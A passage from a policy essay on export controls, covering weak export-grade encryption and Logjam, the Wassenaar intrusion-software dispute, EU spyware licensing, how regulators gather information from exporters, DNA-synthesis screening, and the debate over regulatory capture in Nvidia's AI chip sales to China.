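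This last step would normally take far too long, but most of the calculation depends only on the prime, and administrators had overwhelmingly used the same few primes. After about a week of computing on each of two common primes, the team could break an individual connection in about a minute.

In March 2015 Adrian and colleagues scanned the million most popular domains. About 539,000 had secure sites, and 8.4 percent of these, or roughly 45,000, accepted export-grade Diffie–Hellman. Of those 45,000, 92 percent used one of the two primes. The problem was more common in email, where 14.8 percent of the servers that pass on encrypted mail were vulnerable.

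In 2015, export-grade keys left online voting in an election in New South Wales, Australia, open to attack. The official voting site was securely configured, but according to *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015), it loaded code from an outside company's server that still accepted such keys. Anyone who broke into that connection could have changed the code running in a voter's browser.

Browsers began to refuse short keys, which removed most of the danger, but some servers still supported the old modes. *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021) graded websites on their settings. Insecure ciphers were a reason for 29 percent of the failing grades, and at least four-fifths of the sites that failed partly for this reason still supported export-grade ciphers.

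David Adrian, who led the Logjam paper, concluded in a talk the next year that export rules had weakened protocols until they were "directly harmful" to people using modern cryptography (Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*). The measurements support his claim that users were exposed, but they don't show how many connections criminals or spies intercepted. The rules also aren't solely to blame. The developers of Apache, a widely used web server, first built in the more popular of the two primes in 2005, five years after Washington had stopped requiring weakened encryption. Presumably they wanted to stay compatible with old browsers. Nobody was responsible for removing the weak modes after the law that prompted them was gone.

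The aftermath also doesn't settle whether the limits achieved their purpose. In the 1990s the NSA may have read a good deal of foreign traffic that strong encryption would have hidden, and outsiders can't weigh that against the later damage.

### A control on hacking tools

In 2011, during the Arab Spring, journalists and activists found that Western companies, including Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team, had sold surveillance technology to governments that were jailing and torturing their opponents. Human rights groups sued a French firm over equipment supplied to Libya, and Privacy International pressed the British government to restrict such sales. Britain and France then persuaded the other Wassenaar members to add two kinds of item to the dual-use list in December 2013 (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

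One control covered equipment for monitoring internet traffic across a whole country. It applied only to systems that could work on a national-scale network, extract and index the content of messages, search that content by details such as names or email addresses, and map people's contacts. Few companies objected.

The other concerned "intrusion software", roughly what most people call spyware, and it works in two layers. The definition comes first. Software counts if someone specially designed or modified it to escape detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures, and if it also does at least one of two things:

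- it extracts data from a computer or other networked device, or modifies the data there; or
- it alters the normal path of a program so that the device carries out instructions from outside.

The definition excludes debuggers, tools for taking software apart to study it, copy-protection software, and programs that owners install to track their equipment.

Intrusion software doesn't itself need a licence. The control applies to the things around it, which have these codes on the American list:

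| Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4A005 | Systems, equipment and components specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software |
| 4D004 | Software specially designed for the same purposes |
| 4D001.a | Software for developing or producing the items above |
| 4E001.a | Technology (know-how) for developing, producing or using them |
| 4E001.c | Technology required to develop intrusion software itself |

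The first two rows describe a product like Hacking Team's, which gave police a console for infecting a suspect's phone and collecting its contents. The control sensibly excluded the implant on the phone, because otherwise a victim who carried the phone across a border might count as an exporter.

The last row caused most of the trouble. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. Security researchers write exploits too, because using a flaw is the surest way to prove that it is dangerous. Companies also hire penetration testers to break into their own networks and find weak points. Hacking Team and the companies trying to stop it use much the same know-how.

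Ruohonen and Kimppa find the definition both too broad and too narrow. Firewalls extract data from networks and antivirus programs extract it from computers, so parts of the definition describe the monitoring tools that intrusion software has to evade. The definition also misses many attacks because they don't, in any clear sense, feed a device instructions from outside. But in 2015 Access Now, a digital-rights group, compared the entries with the documentation of existing products and found both entries narrowly tailored. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Ruohonen and Kimppa considered what the words could cover, while Access Now started from products that companies were selling.

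### The American proposal

After the December 2013 agreement, the United States took 17 months to draft a rule to put the new entries into American law. BIS published it in the Federal Register on 20 May 2015, the day the Logjam team announced its results. The proposed rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would require a licence to export these items to any country except Canada. It would allow almost no exceptions beyond exports for the US government, and it would remove an exemption for mass-market software that would have covered some of the products.

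BIS also went further than the Wassenaar text in explaining the terms. It said the entries covered penetration-testing products and that the controlled technology included "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. It would look favourably on exports to most American subsidiaries abroad, to business partners in certain allied countries, and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It would presume denial for anything that had or supported a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence, or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Applicants might have to hand over source code.

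The agency did not have to ask for comments, because the law exempts rules on military and foreign affairs. It asked anyway, and admitted that it didn't know how the rule would affect business. One of its questions was whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research, and how.

Companies and the EFF quickly objected to the proposed rules. A Google spokesperson called them dangerously broad and vague, and warned of a licensing burden on companies that run programmes to find flaws in their own products. Symantec and FireEye, which sell security software, said the definition covered ordinary protective products that hook into a system and modify its code. The EFF criticised the phrase about proprietary research. By July, FireEye, Synack and others had formed a coalition against the proposal.

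The most concrete objections involved deemed exports, which depend on the nationality of whoever receives the technology. In a July 2015 letter to BIS, quoted by SecurityWeek, four members of Congress wrote that people who find a flaw often report it to an anonymous email address set up by the software maker, so they can't know the reader's nationality. They also wrote that companies might be unable to share threat data with their own foreign offices, at least in time to be useful. Harley Geiger of the security company Rapid7 made a similar point about sending testing software between subsidiaries.

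The exemption for published work, already odd for algorithms, seemed even odder for intrusion software. A researcher could publish a flaw where any criminal could read about it, but might need a licence to report it privately to the foreign company that made the product. The exemption does little harm in other fields because scientists want to publish anyway, but security researchers usually want to keep a flaw quiet until the maker has fixed it.

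The Logjam team, for example, had members in France and the United States who must have exchanged attack code before publication. The proposal probably wouldn't have covered their attack, because it intercepts connections and doesn't break into a device, but plenty of similar research does involve breaking into devices.

BIS received more than 260 comments. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that they were "virtually all" negative, although some praised the rule's aims and suggested changes. Hall's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* (2016) reports that over a hundred members of Congress asked the national security adviser to step in. BIS withdrew the proposal in July 2015, about two months after publishing it.

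### Back to Wassenaar

Withdrawing the draft left the United States committed to an entry it was not enforcing. Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to companies on 1 March 2016 that the government had asked the other members to delete the control on technology for developing intrusion software, the last row of the table above. The government also began taking outside specialists to the talks, including Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company.

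The request needed consensus, and in December 2016 the other members accepted only minor changes. SecurityWeek described the EU's motives as mainly political and the American ones as mainly economic, which is a little unfair to the researchers. More than half the members belonged to the EU, and many had written the entry into law, so they had less reason than the United States to reopen it.

The lobbying continued in April 2017, when a coalition that included Symantec, Microsoft, Intel and Raytheon, together with the software trade association BSA, urged the Trump administration not to adopt the entry as it stood. BSA (2017) claimed that in some countries that had adopted the entry, the controls had also failed to stop the sales they were aimed at.

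In December 2017 the members agreed on a narrower text. According to Hinck, it made four changes:

- The software entry had covered programs specially designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software. It now covered those specially designed for "command and control" of it.
- Software that carries out updates authorised by a system's owner or operator was no longer covered.
- The technology controls no longer applied to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, meaning the exchange of information needed to fix a flaw or deal with an attack.
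- A note preserved governments' right to check that people who claimed those exemptions were entitled to them.

Moussouris argues in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that, under the old text, defenders responding to an outbreak like WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in May 2017, could have spent days or weeks on licence paperwork to send technical analysis across borders. She called the changes a victory, though an imperfect one.

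Security companies didn't get everything they wanted, since the definition of intrusion software stayed as broad as before and the exemptions don't mention penetration testing. Commerce could have proposed a new rule based on the amended entry in 2018, but it adopted the entry only in 2021, eight years after the original agreement. The American version includes a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which permits shipments to most destinations for disclosure, incident response and some other security work.

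### The European path

The EU had added the entry to its control list by 2015. Several of the companies exposed after the Arab Spring were European, and EU institutions were under pressure to act. Debate there was mostly about how much further to go. A revised regulation in 2021 added a catch-all control for unlisted surveillance items that a buyer may intend to use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights.

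The entry had some effect. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, collected the EU's licensing figures. EU governments issued between 7 and 25 licences a year for intrusion-software items from 2015 to 2021. In 2017, the only year for which the study breaks down refusals, they granted 16 and refused 13, a high refusal rate for exports that had needed no special permission a few years earlier. The figures don't show what the products were, though, and some may have been advanced penetration-testing tools.

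If the 2013 text had obstructed ordinary security work as badly as American companies predicted, one would expect many licence applications or loud complaints from European researchers. Seven to 25 licences a year is a small number. European authorities may have read the text narrowly, or many researchers may have ignored it. Either way, the text did less damage in Europe than the predictions suggested, and part of the alarm in 2015 was about how BIS proposed to apply it.

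Europe started sooner, but spyware still reached governments that misused it. In 2021 the Pegasus Project, an investigation by journalists, reported that several EU governments had bought from NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. A committee of the European Parliament later found that some had used spyware against critics and political opponents. EU export licensing would rarely have stopped this, since sales of these items between member states don't need a licence. Bromley and Maletta also cite a report that the Greek government had admitted licensing the export of another spyware product, Predator, to Madagascar. As of September 2025, they knew of no case in which a government or company had invoked the 2021 catch-all.

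### Korzak's three lessons

Elaine Korzak (2025), a researcher at Berkeley, compares the two paths in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* and draws three lessons, beginning with the interests at stake. Export controls traditionally balance the profits from a sale against national or international security. The intrusion-software entry added human rights, which had motivated it, and the security of everyone's networks, which it unintentionally threatened. Governments weigh these interests differently, so they can agree on a text while disagreeing about its purpose. American reforms since then have been more about competition with China than human rights.

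Her next lesson is that Wassenaar controls are contentious. She argues that the fight in Washington stalled international progress on spyware for several years, and that, at least in the United States, cybersecurity overshadowed the original concern with repression. She concludes that governments should use several measures rather than rely on one. The advice is sound, though her own comparison suggests that the controls are not contentious everywhere, since the EU adopted the same wording with much less opposition. The United States had a large security industry, a draft that went beyond the agreed text, and veterans of the encryption fight, such as the EFF, who knew how to oppose an export rule.

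Finally, she thinks such controls have inherent limits. They cover only a small part of the spyware market and leave out countries that haven't joined Wassenaar, and companies can move their offices to places with looser rules. Each member also applies the controls in its own way, so nobody can judge the controls without data on what each member has approved and refused. The European figures support her point. Only 14 member states reported their surveillance exports for 2022. In 2021 and 2022 together, the EU recorded just two licence applications for digital forensics tools, which extract data from seized phones and computers, although at least 15 companies in the EU make them.

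### Would earlier consultation have saved years?

The usual moral has strong support where the wording itself is concerned. Governments agreed on the 2013 text without much public discussion. Once BIS asked, companies and researchers identified the main defects within 60 days. Outside specialists joined the talks in June 2016 and helped produce a better text by the end of 2017. If Britain and France had shown their draft to a few dozen professional exploit writers, someone would almost certainly have asked about vulnerability disclosure.

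They had also been warned, though slightly late. In March 2014 Digitale Gesellschaft (2014), a German digital-rights group, published a report with British and American partners on controlling exports of surveillance technology. It used the encryption fight as an example of how broad controls could do more harm than good. The groups wanted controls, so a government could not have dismissed their warning as industry self-interest.

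But the lack of earlier consultation accounts for only part of the delay. BIS took 17 months to publish a draft, and the dispute and renegotiation took another 31. After the members agreed on the exemptions, the United States took nearly four more years to adopt them. Earlier consultation might have saved most of the 31 months, but it would not obviously have shortened the rest, which depended on how much priority the American government gave the matter.

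The encryption case also shows the risk of consulting too narrowly. The 40-bit limit came out of a deal between the NSA and a trade association, in which the companies got quick approvals and the agency got keys it could break. Internet users had no part in the deal, yet it was their connections that Logjam could still break in 2015.

Something similar might be true of spyware. On this reading, the security industry had legitimate complaints but used them to delay a control that would have benefited dissidents and journalists, who were less able to get attention. The United States had no licence requirement specific to these items for about eight years, during which the spyware trade grew.

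The direct harm from this was probably small. The companies whose sales prompted the entry were European, and their governments did adopt it. Of the 43 spyware makers that Bromley and Maletta identified in 2025, one was American and 25 were in Israel, Italy or India. An American licence requirement in 2015 would have applied to few spyware sales and a great many transfers by security researchers.

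The indirect harm is harder to estimate. For two years American diplomats worked to narrow the entry when they might have been pressing other countries to apply it. Israel, which isn't a member of Wassenaar but copies much of its list, proposed a more rigorous definition of intrusion software in early 2016 and substantially loosened its licensing a few months later. The American retreat may have made the loosening easier, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

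Hinck notes that human rights and internet-freedom groups also joined companies in opposing the 2015 proposal, even though campaigners had asked for controls in the first place and Access Now defended the Wassenaar text. Many of these groups depend on security researchers to find spyware on activists' phones.

The government could have used the Entity List all along. In November 2021 BIS added NSO Group and another Israeli spyware firm, Candiru, and in 2023 it added companies behind Predator. A listing restricts what American suppliers can sell to a firm, which may hurt it, but doesn't control the firm's own sales to governments. Because the list names companies, BIS didn't need to define intrusion software, and it could have listed Hacking Team in 2015 without affecting penetration testers.

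By then, US officials had also written a better definition. A March 2023 executive order that restricts the government's own use of commercial spyware defines it as a complete software suite that gives remote access to a computer without the consent of its user, administrator or owner. The 2013 definition never mentions consent, which is the most obvious difference between a penetration test and an attack. The drafters may have left it out because consent isn't visible in code. An exporter has to find out what the customer plans to do, and a list entry based on technical functions can't replace that know-your-customer check.

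Security professionals would probably have suggested something like this if anyone had asked them in 2013. They would have been less likely to describe what the spyware did to its targets, most of whom lived under the governments that had bought it and were unlikely to see a notice in the Federal Register.

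## How governments and exporters exchange information

The 260 comments on intrusion software came through the Federal Register, where anyone can read a proposed rule and respond to it. Export-control agencies get most of their information about companies less publicly, through committees whose members hold security clearances, letters to individual firms, phone calls, and companies' own admissions of violations. Before a rule exists, officials need to know what a technology can do and who else makes it, and afterwards they mostly need to know who is buying it.

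### Before a rule

BIS has had technical advisory committees since the 1970s. Each covers a field, such as sensors or information systems. The members are mostly company engineers and compliance managers who serve without pay. They tell BIS what products can do, whether foreign firms sell the same thing, and whether a proposed parameter makes sense. In return, they see some of the agency's plans early, in closed sessions. BIS doesn't have to take their advice, though it did when it wrote the TPP formula.

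*Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls*, a 2023 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the committee on emerging technology. Its members come from industry and government, hold secret-level clearances, and meet quarterly to identify technologies that may need controls and suggest parameters. CNAS thinks other agencies should copy the committee, but lists classified data, the need for clearances, and cultural differences between companies and government as obstacles. The clearance requirement probably matters most for AI, because clearances generally go only to American citizens, which rules out many of the people who build the technology.

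The exchange is also lopsided. According to CNAS, officials send companies urgent requests for technical specifications but won't tell them about coming controls as early as the companies want. Officials fear that companies would lobby against the controls, or tip off foreign buyers, who would stockpile. Both fears are reasonable. In August 2023, two months before BIS tightened its chip rule, the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because rumours had led them to expect new limits.

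CNAS suggests that the government get more of its technical analysis from universities, think tanks and federally funded research centres, which have less to gain from a weak rule. This would help with questions like what a chip can do, but less with what companies will sell next year, because outsiders don't know companies' plans.

Congress tried a more open method in 2018, when ECRA required the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security and to take public comments before controlling them. That November BIS published a notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, listing fourteen categories, from brain–computer interfaces to hypersonics (flight at more than five times the speed of sound). The AI category had eleven entries, including computer vision, speech processing and natural language processing, which together cover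 most of the field. BIS asked how to define these technologies, how advanced other countries were in them, and how controls would affect American research.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received more than 200 comments in about seven weeks, but few controls followed. In 2021 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticised the department for acting too slowly. In 2022 BIS stopped trying to separate "emerging" technologies from "foundational" ones.

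*The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on BIS being slow. The University of Maryland team examined whether the United States could restrict each of five technologies from the list, and whether enough of the people involved would want it to. Only hypersonics passed both tests, and only if the aim was to keep more countries from acquiring the technology. Some people wanted controls on computer vision, but it was already too widely available, mostly as software. Controls on quantum computing, quantum sensing and advanced navigation would have worked for a while, but the danger was not clear enough to persuade the companies and officials who would bear the burden.

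The paper acknowledges that its placements are subjective and take the point of view of an American security official. Still, its argument suggests that another round of comments would not have produced a much longer list. By 2019, BIS had plenty of information but lacked agreement on how much commercial loss a possible danger justified, and a comment period is a poor way to reach that agreement.

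BIS can also control an item first and discuss it later. Since 2012 it has had a set of temporary codes, known as 0Y521, for items that no list covers but that officials think could give an adversary a significant advantage. Items in these codes need a licence to be exported to any country except Canada. The listing lapses after a year unless BIS extends it, normally while the government tries to persuade other countries to adopt the same control.

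In January 2020 BIS used the code for software, 0D521, on a kind of AI. The entry covered programs that train a neural network to find objects, such as vehicles or houses, in satellite images and similar data. To count, a program had to do four things:

- give the user a graphical interface for marking examples of the object
- standardise the examples by scale, colour and rotation
- train the network on them
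- use the trained network to identify the object in new images

Software that did the last three but had no graphical interface fell outside the entry. BIS took comments after the rule was in force, and extended the listing in 2021 and 2022. The method is quick, and its time limit, unlike an ordinary list entry, makes officials return to the question. But a definition BIS writes without consultation tends to describe one existing product, and programmers can easily leave out a feature to avoid the control.

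### Questions, letters and confessions

Once a rule is in force, a company that is unsure how it applies may ask BIS for an advisory opinion, which is supposed to arrive within 30 days. BIS publishes some of these opinions with the company's name removed, so its answer to one company can guide others in the industry. In a 2009 opinion, BIS advised that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that people in cloud computing cited this opinion widely. It held for 17 years, until the remote-access rule of November 2026 made a large exception for AI chips.

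An opinion like this answers the question someone asked, based on the facts at the time. In 2009 nobody in Beijing was renting thousands of chips in Malaysia to train a language model. When the facts changed, BIS had no routine for reviewing its old answer, and companies had no reason to ask for a review.

The agency makes the first contact when it sends an is-informed letter. On 26 August 2022 BIS wrote to Nvidia that its A100 and H100 chips now needed a licence for China, six weeks before it published a rule applying the requirement to all exporters. The letter removed the chance to stockpile chips before the rule came out, at least from the most important supplier. The public found out because Nvidia, as a listed company, had to tell its shareholders.

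BIS can easily send and withdraw letters. In May 2025 it told the main suppliers of chip-design software that their sales to China needed licences, then lifted the requirement about six weeks later, after a trade truce with Beijing. A published rule would have left a clearer record of what the danger was and why it had passed. Other firms also can't learn from a letter they haven't seen, and a competitor that didn't get one may keep selling. Even so, the government keeps finding new uses for letters, as with the one it sent to the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the November rule lets BIS notify a party that particular chips pose an unacceptable risk of ending up in a restricted data centre.

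Companies are supposed to handle export controls day to day through compliance programmes. In its *Export Compliance Guidelines* (2017), BIS recommends management commitment, risk assessment, licensing procedures, record-keeping, training, audits, a way to handle violations, and an up-to-date written manual. The law doesn't generally require such a programme, but BIS considers it when setting a penalty. Coastal PVA, the brush maker, had no formal procedures, which is understandable in a small firm.

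It is harder to tell who runs export compliance at Nvidia. After questioning the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its top lawyer, Tim Teter, on successive days in December 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks said that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of it. Huang had named Teter, but Teter had said he wasn't really in charge (Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026)). Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thought Nvidia had the controls of a company that makes chips for video games. Nvidia says it has a team that works to keep its products from bad actors. Just before the interviews, it announced that it would hire three compliance and security officers who report to Huang, and would require some AI data centres abroad to use a tool that verifies the location and identity of their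 chips (The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026)).

A more ordinary problem with know-your-customer checks is that the supplier usually knows only the next company in the supply chain. Huang told senators on 3 December that people are smuggling advanced chips into China through Nvidia's customers' customers or buyers further down the chain (ABC Color's *El Secretario de Comercio de EEUU no detuvo la venta de chips* (2026)). His explanation is probably true of much smuggling, but it also serves Nvidia's interests.

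Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company at the centre of the scandal, was a direct customer of Nvidia and bought up to $13 billion of its servers. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether some of them went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia decided in October 2025 to block sales to Megaspeed, but Teter told Congress that he may not have informed Nvidia's customers in South-East Asia, so some of them may have kept supplying it (The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*). A supplier's suspicions are some of the most useful information in the export-control system, but no rule clearly requires the supplier to share them with other sellers.

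Governments don't always do better than exporters at checking buyers. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a Chinese company that the Commerce Department had cleared to buy Nvidia chips. Reporters found an empty building at its address near Beijing, and the property managers had no record of the company.

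A company that finds it has broken the rules can report itself to BIS by sending a first notice, and then has 180 days to deliver a full account. BIS counts the disclosure heavily in the company's favour and has promised to deal with minor cases within 60 days. In 2023 its enforcement chief warned that BIS would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. The same week, the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei after Seagate's two main competitors had stopped. BIS also began to offer credit to companies that reported others. In a market with three suppliers, such reports may be more useful than self-reporting, since competitors notice lost sales.

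All of this assumes that BIS acts on the information it receives. Four people familiar with its enforcement arm told CBS that dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025. One said 50 or 60 cases had been "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Frustrated investigators took their leads to the FBI (CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). The sources are anonymous, and a spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calls any claim that Lutnick interfered "completely false". It is easier to check that Commerce added no company to its trade blacklist for 18 months, the longest gap in over a decade, until it listed Megaspeed in November 2026.

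### Toshiba's false paperwork

Japan built its main channel for exchanging information with exporters after Toshiba Machine misled the government about a sale to the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s the company sold the Soviets milling machines that could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, which CoCom's rules barred. It told the Ministry of International Trade and Industry that it was exporting a simpler model that needed no special approval, and the ministry believed it. In late 1985 a former employee of the trading company that had helped arrange the sale reported it to CoCom. The ministry asked Toshiba Machine, which denied everything, and officials again accepted its answer.

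The story became public in 1987. Members of the US Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, the parent company's chairman and president resigned, and Japan raised its penalties. Officials had relied on the exporter for information and had no other source.

In 1989 Japanese industry set up the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC) with the government's support. It is a non-profit funded largely by membership fees and sales of its publications and courses. Its most useful product is a set of forms, one for each entry on the Japanese control list, that take an engineer through the parameters one by one, so that two companies with the same machine should reach the same classification. CISTEC also sells a database of foreign organisations that may be involved in weapons work, sets examinations for compliance staff, and supplies a model compliance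 programme that small firms can adapt.

CISTEC also passes information from companies to the government. Committees of its member companies collect complaints about unclear entries and take them to the ministry, and CISTEC comments on American and European rules too. Officials therefore hear the view of an industry, and competitors have presumably filtered out the most self-serving requests. A small exporter can also get advice from CISTEC without giving the regulator its name, which it might hesitate to give BIS.

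The arrangement doesn't settle the meaning of a term in the rules if the ministry hasn't defined it. In 2020 Tokyo police arrested three men from Ohkawara Kakohki, which makes spray dryers, for exporting them without a licence. Spray dryers turn liquids into powders such as instant coffee, but a model that can be sterilised without taking it apart might also help someone produce a biological weapon. The case depended on how thoroughly a machine must sterilise itself to count as sterilisable under the rules, and exporters had been classifying these machines for years with no agreed test for this. One of the men died of cancer after courts repeatedly refused him bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2021, and in 2025 the Tokyo High Court held that the investigation had been illegal.

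### Brussels and Wiesbaden

The European Union consults more formally and slowly than Japan. The Commission ran a public consultation on its dual-use rules in 2015 and proposed a new regulation in 2016, which the EU adopted in 2021. The regulation sets up a coordination group of national officials that can consult exporters and other interested parties when it thinks this necessary. It also requires companies to tell their national authority when their own checks show that a sale falls under the surveillance catch-all. The authority then decides whether the sale needs a licence.

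Companies and human rights groups both asked what those checks should involve. The Commission published draft guidance for comment in 2023 and a final version in October 2024, three years after the duty took effect. The comments improved the text, but in the meantime exporters had to guess what was expected of them. National authorities issue the licences, so a German firm's experience with its licensing office reaches the Commission only if somebody passes it on.

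The Wiesbaden Process covers more countries but does less in each. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, partly through export controls. It also calls on states to find ways "to work with and inform industry and the public" about these obligations. Many states had no export-control office, and their companies had never heard of one. The process began in 2012, when Germany and the UN's disarmament office invited industry associations to a conference in Wiesbaden. They have since held more meetings there and in other regions.

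At these meetings, companies describe how they screen buyers and officials describe what the resolution requires, but nobody there can change a rule or grant a licence. Most of the companies that attend already have compliance departments, while brokers who would sell a controlled valve to anyone stay away. The meetings mostly help governments that are writing their first control list and can hear from exporters who have worked under one for decades.

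### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have gone further than most exporters, largely by choice. A customer sends a genetic sequence as a file, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. This is useful in medicine and ordinary biology, but someone could also try to order part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin.

In 2009 several of the largest suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares each order with a database that the consortium built partly from official lists of dangerous organisms, including the Australia Group's export-control list. If the software finds a match, a biologist reviews the order and asks the customer what it is for. The company may refuse the order or call the authorities. The consortium says its members have about 80 percent of the world's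 gene synthesis capacity.

Export-control lists are weak here because they name organisms and toxins, while the screener sees a genetic sequence and has to decide whether it resembles something on the list. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found that screening software did not reliably recognise versions of dangerous proteins that AI design tools had altered.

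The team came from Microsoft, the DNA companies and the firms that write the screening software, and it handled the discovery much as security researchers handle a software flaw. It told the people who could fix the problem, waited until they had distributed updates, and then published. An international biosecurity body holds the most sensitive data and decides who may see it. After the updates, the tools caught on average about 97 percent of the altered versions most likely to still work. That likelihood is a computer prediction, because the team produced no physical proteins.

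None of this required a change to the official lists. The Australia Group would have had to agree on new wording by consensus, while a few companies updated their software within months. But nobody can make a supplier outside the consortium install the update. Screening costs money and annoys customers, so companies that screen carefully are at a disadvantage against those that don't. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, which would have rewarded companies for screening. A May 2025 executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that policy, and they missed the deadline.

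### Nvidia and the charge of capture

A regulator that depends on companies for information may come to serve them instead of the public, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that this usually happens. Nvidia's sales to China are a good test of whether it happens with export controls, because in 2025 the American government reversed its policy twice in the company's favour.

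In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell. In July, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the company said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. In August the President announced that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Chinese regulators then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

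The second reversal, in December 2025, concerned the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and so has more than three times the TPP at which BIS's strictest controls begin. The January 2026 rule that put this into effect allowed case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the government had in mind, has a TPP just below that limit. BIS seems to have set the limits to fit these two existing chips, although in the 2023 rule it had tried to stop companies from designing chips to get around its limits.

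Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what a company sold to American customers, buyers had to screen their own users, and an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The chips were also subject to a 25 percent tariff when they entered the United States on their way to China, so the government earned money from each sale it was supposed to judge on security grounds. According to Meeks, Teter testified that the President had personally negotiated the government's share with Huang, that Teter had warned there was no lawful way to simply hand over profits, and that the administration then came up with the tariff (The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*). The New Republic article is openly hostile to the deal,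 but the tariff is not in dispute.

Much else looks like capture. Nvidia increased its lobbying spending from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its lobbyists from four to 34 (CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*). People familiar with the contacts told CBS that Teter sometimes called Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, several times a day. Nvidia describes this as respectful back-and-forth. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies.

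In early 2026 Commerce showed Nvidia a draft of the conditions. Nvidia passed it to Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps to Tencent and Baidu. The companies suggested edits, and Teter joined a call with American agencies to explain their position. The Straits Times reports that, according to the House committee's summary of his testimony, Kessler had asked him to join. Nobody has shown that Commerce adopted any of the edits. Asking buyers whether they can meet a condition is reasonable in itself, since a condition that nobody can meet amounts to a ban. But some of these buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes help the Chinese military, and the public learned of the exchange only because Congress questioned Teter under oath.

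There is also substantial evidence against capture. BIS restricted Nvidia's best products in 2022 and 2023 over the company's objections, and the administration that approved the H200 had earlier blocked the H20. Nvidia also asked to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China, and the government never agreed (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). The committee's records show that companies sought permission to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved a little over 879,000, about a quarter (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)). A fully captured agency would presumably have approved more, though companies that expect cuts may inflate their requests.

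Kessler and Huang also argued on policy grounds that selling American chips to China under conditions keeps it dependent on them, and that a ban would help Chinese chipmakers. Reasonable people believe this, but it doesn't explain the choice of buyers. Tencent got 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, and all four are on the Pentagon's list (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). Together they account for 31 percent of the total.

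BIS itself does not look captured. Its investigators and licensing officers seem to have resisted pressure from the head of the agency, the Commerce Secretary and, in the case of the H200, the President. They are probably among the people now talking to reporters. The Pentagon can ordinarily appeal a licence as far as the White House, but that safeguard does little if the White House has already made the deal. Lutnick may have gone further than the President wanted. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites sources who say that Trump approved new curbs three times and that Lutnick held them up.

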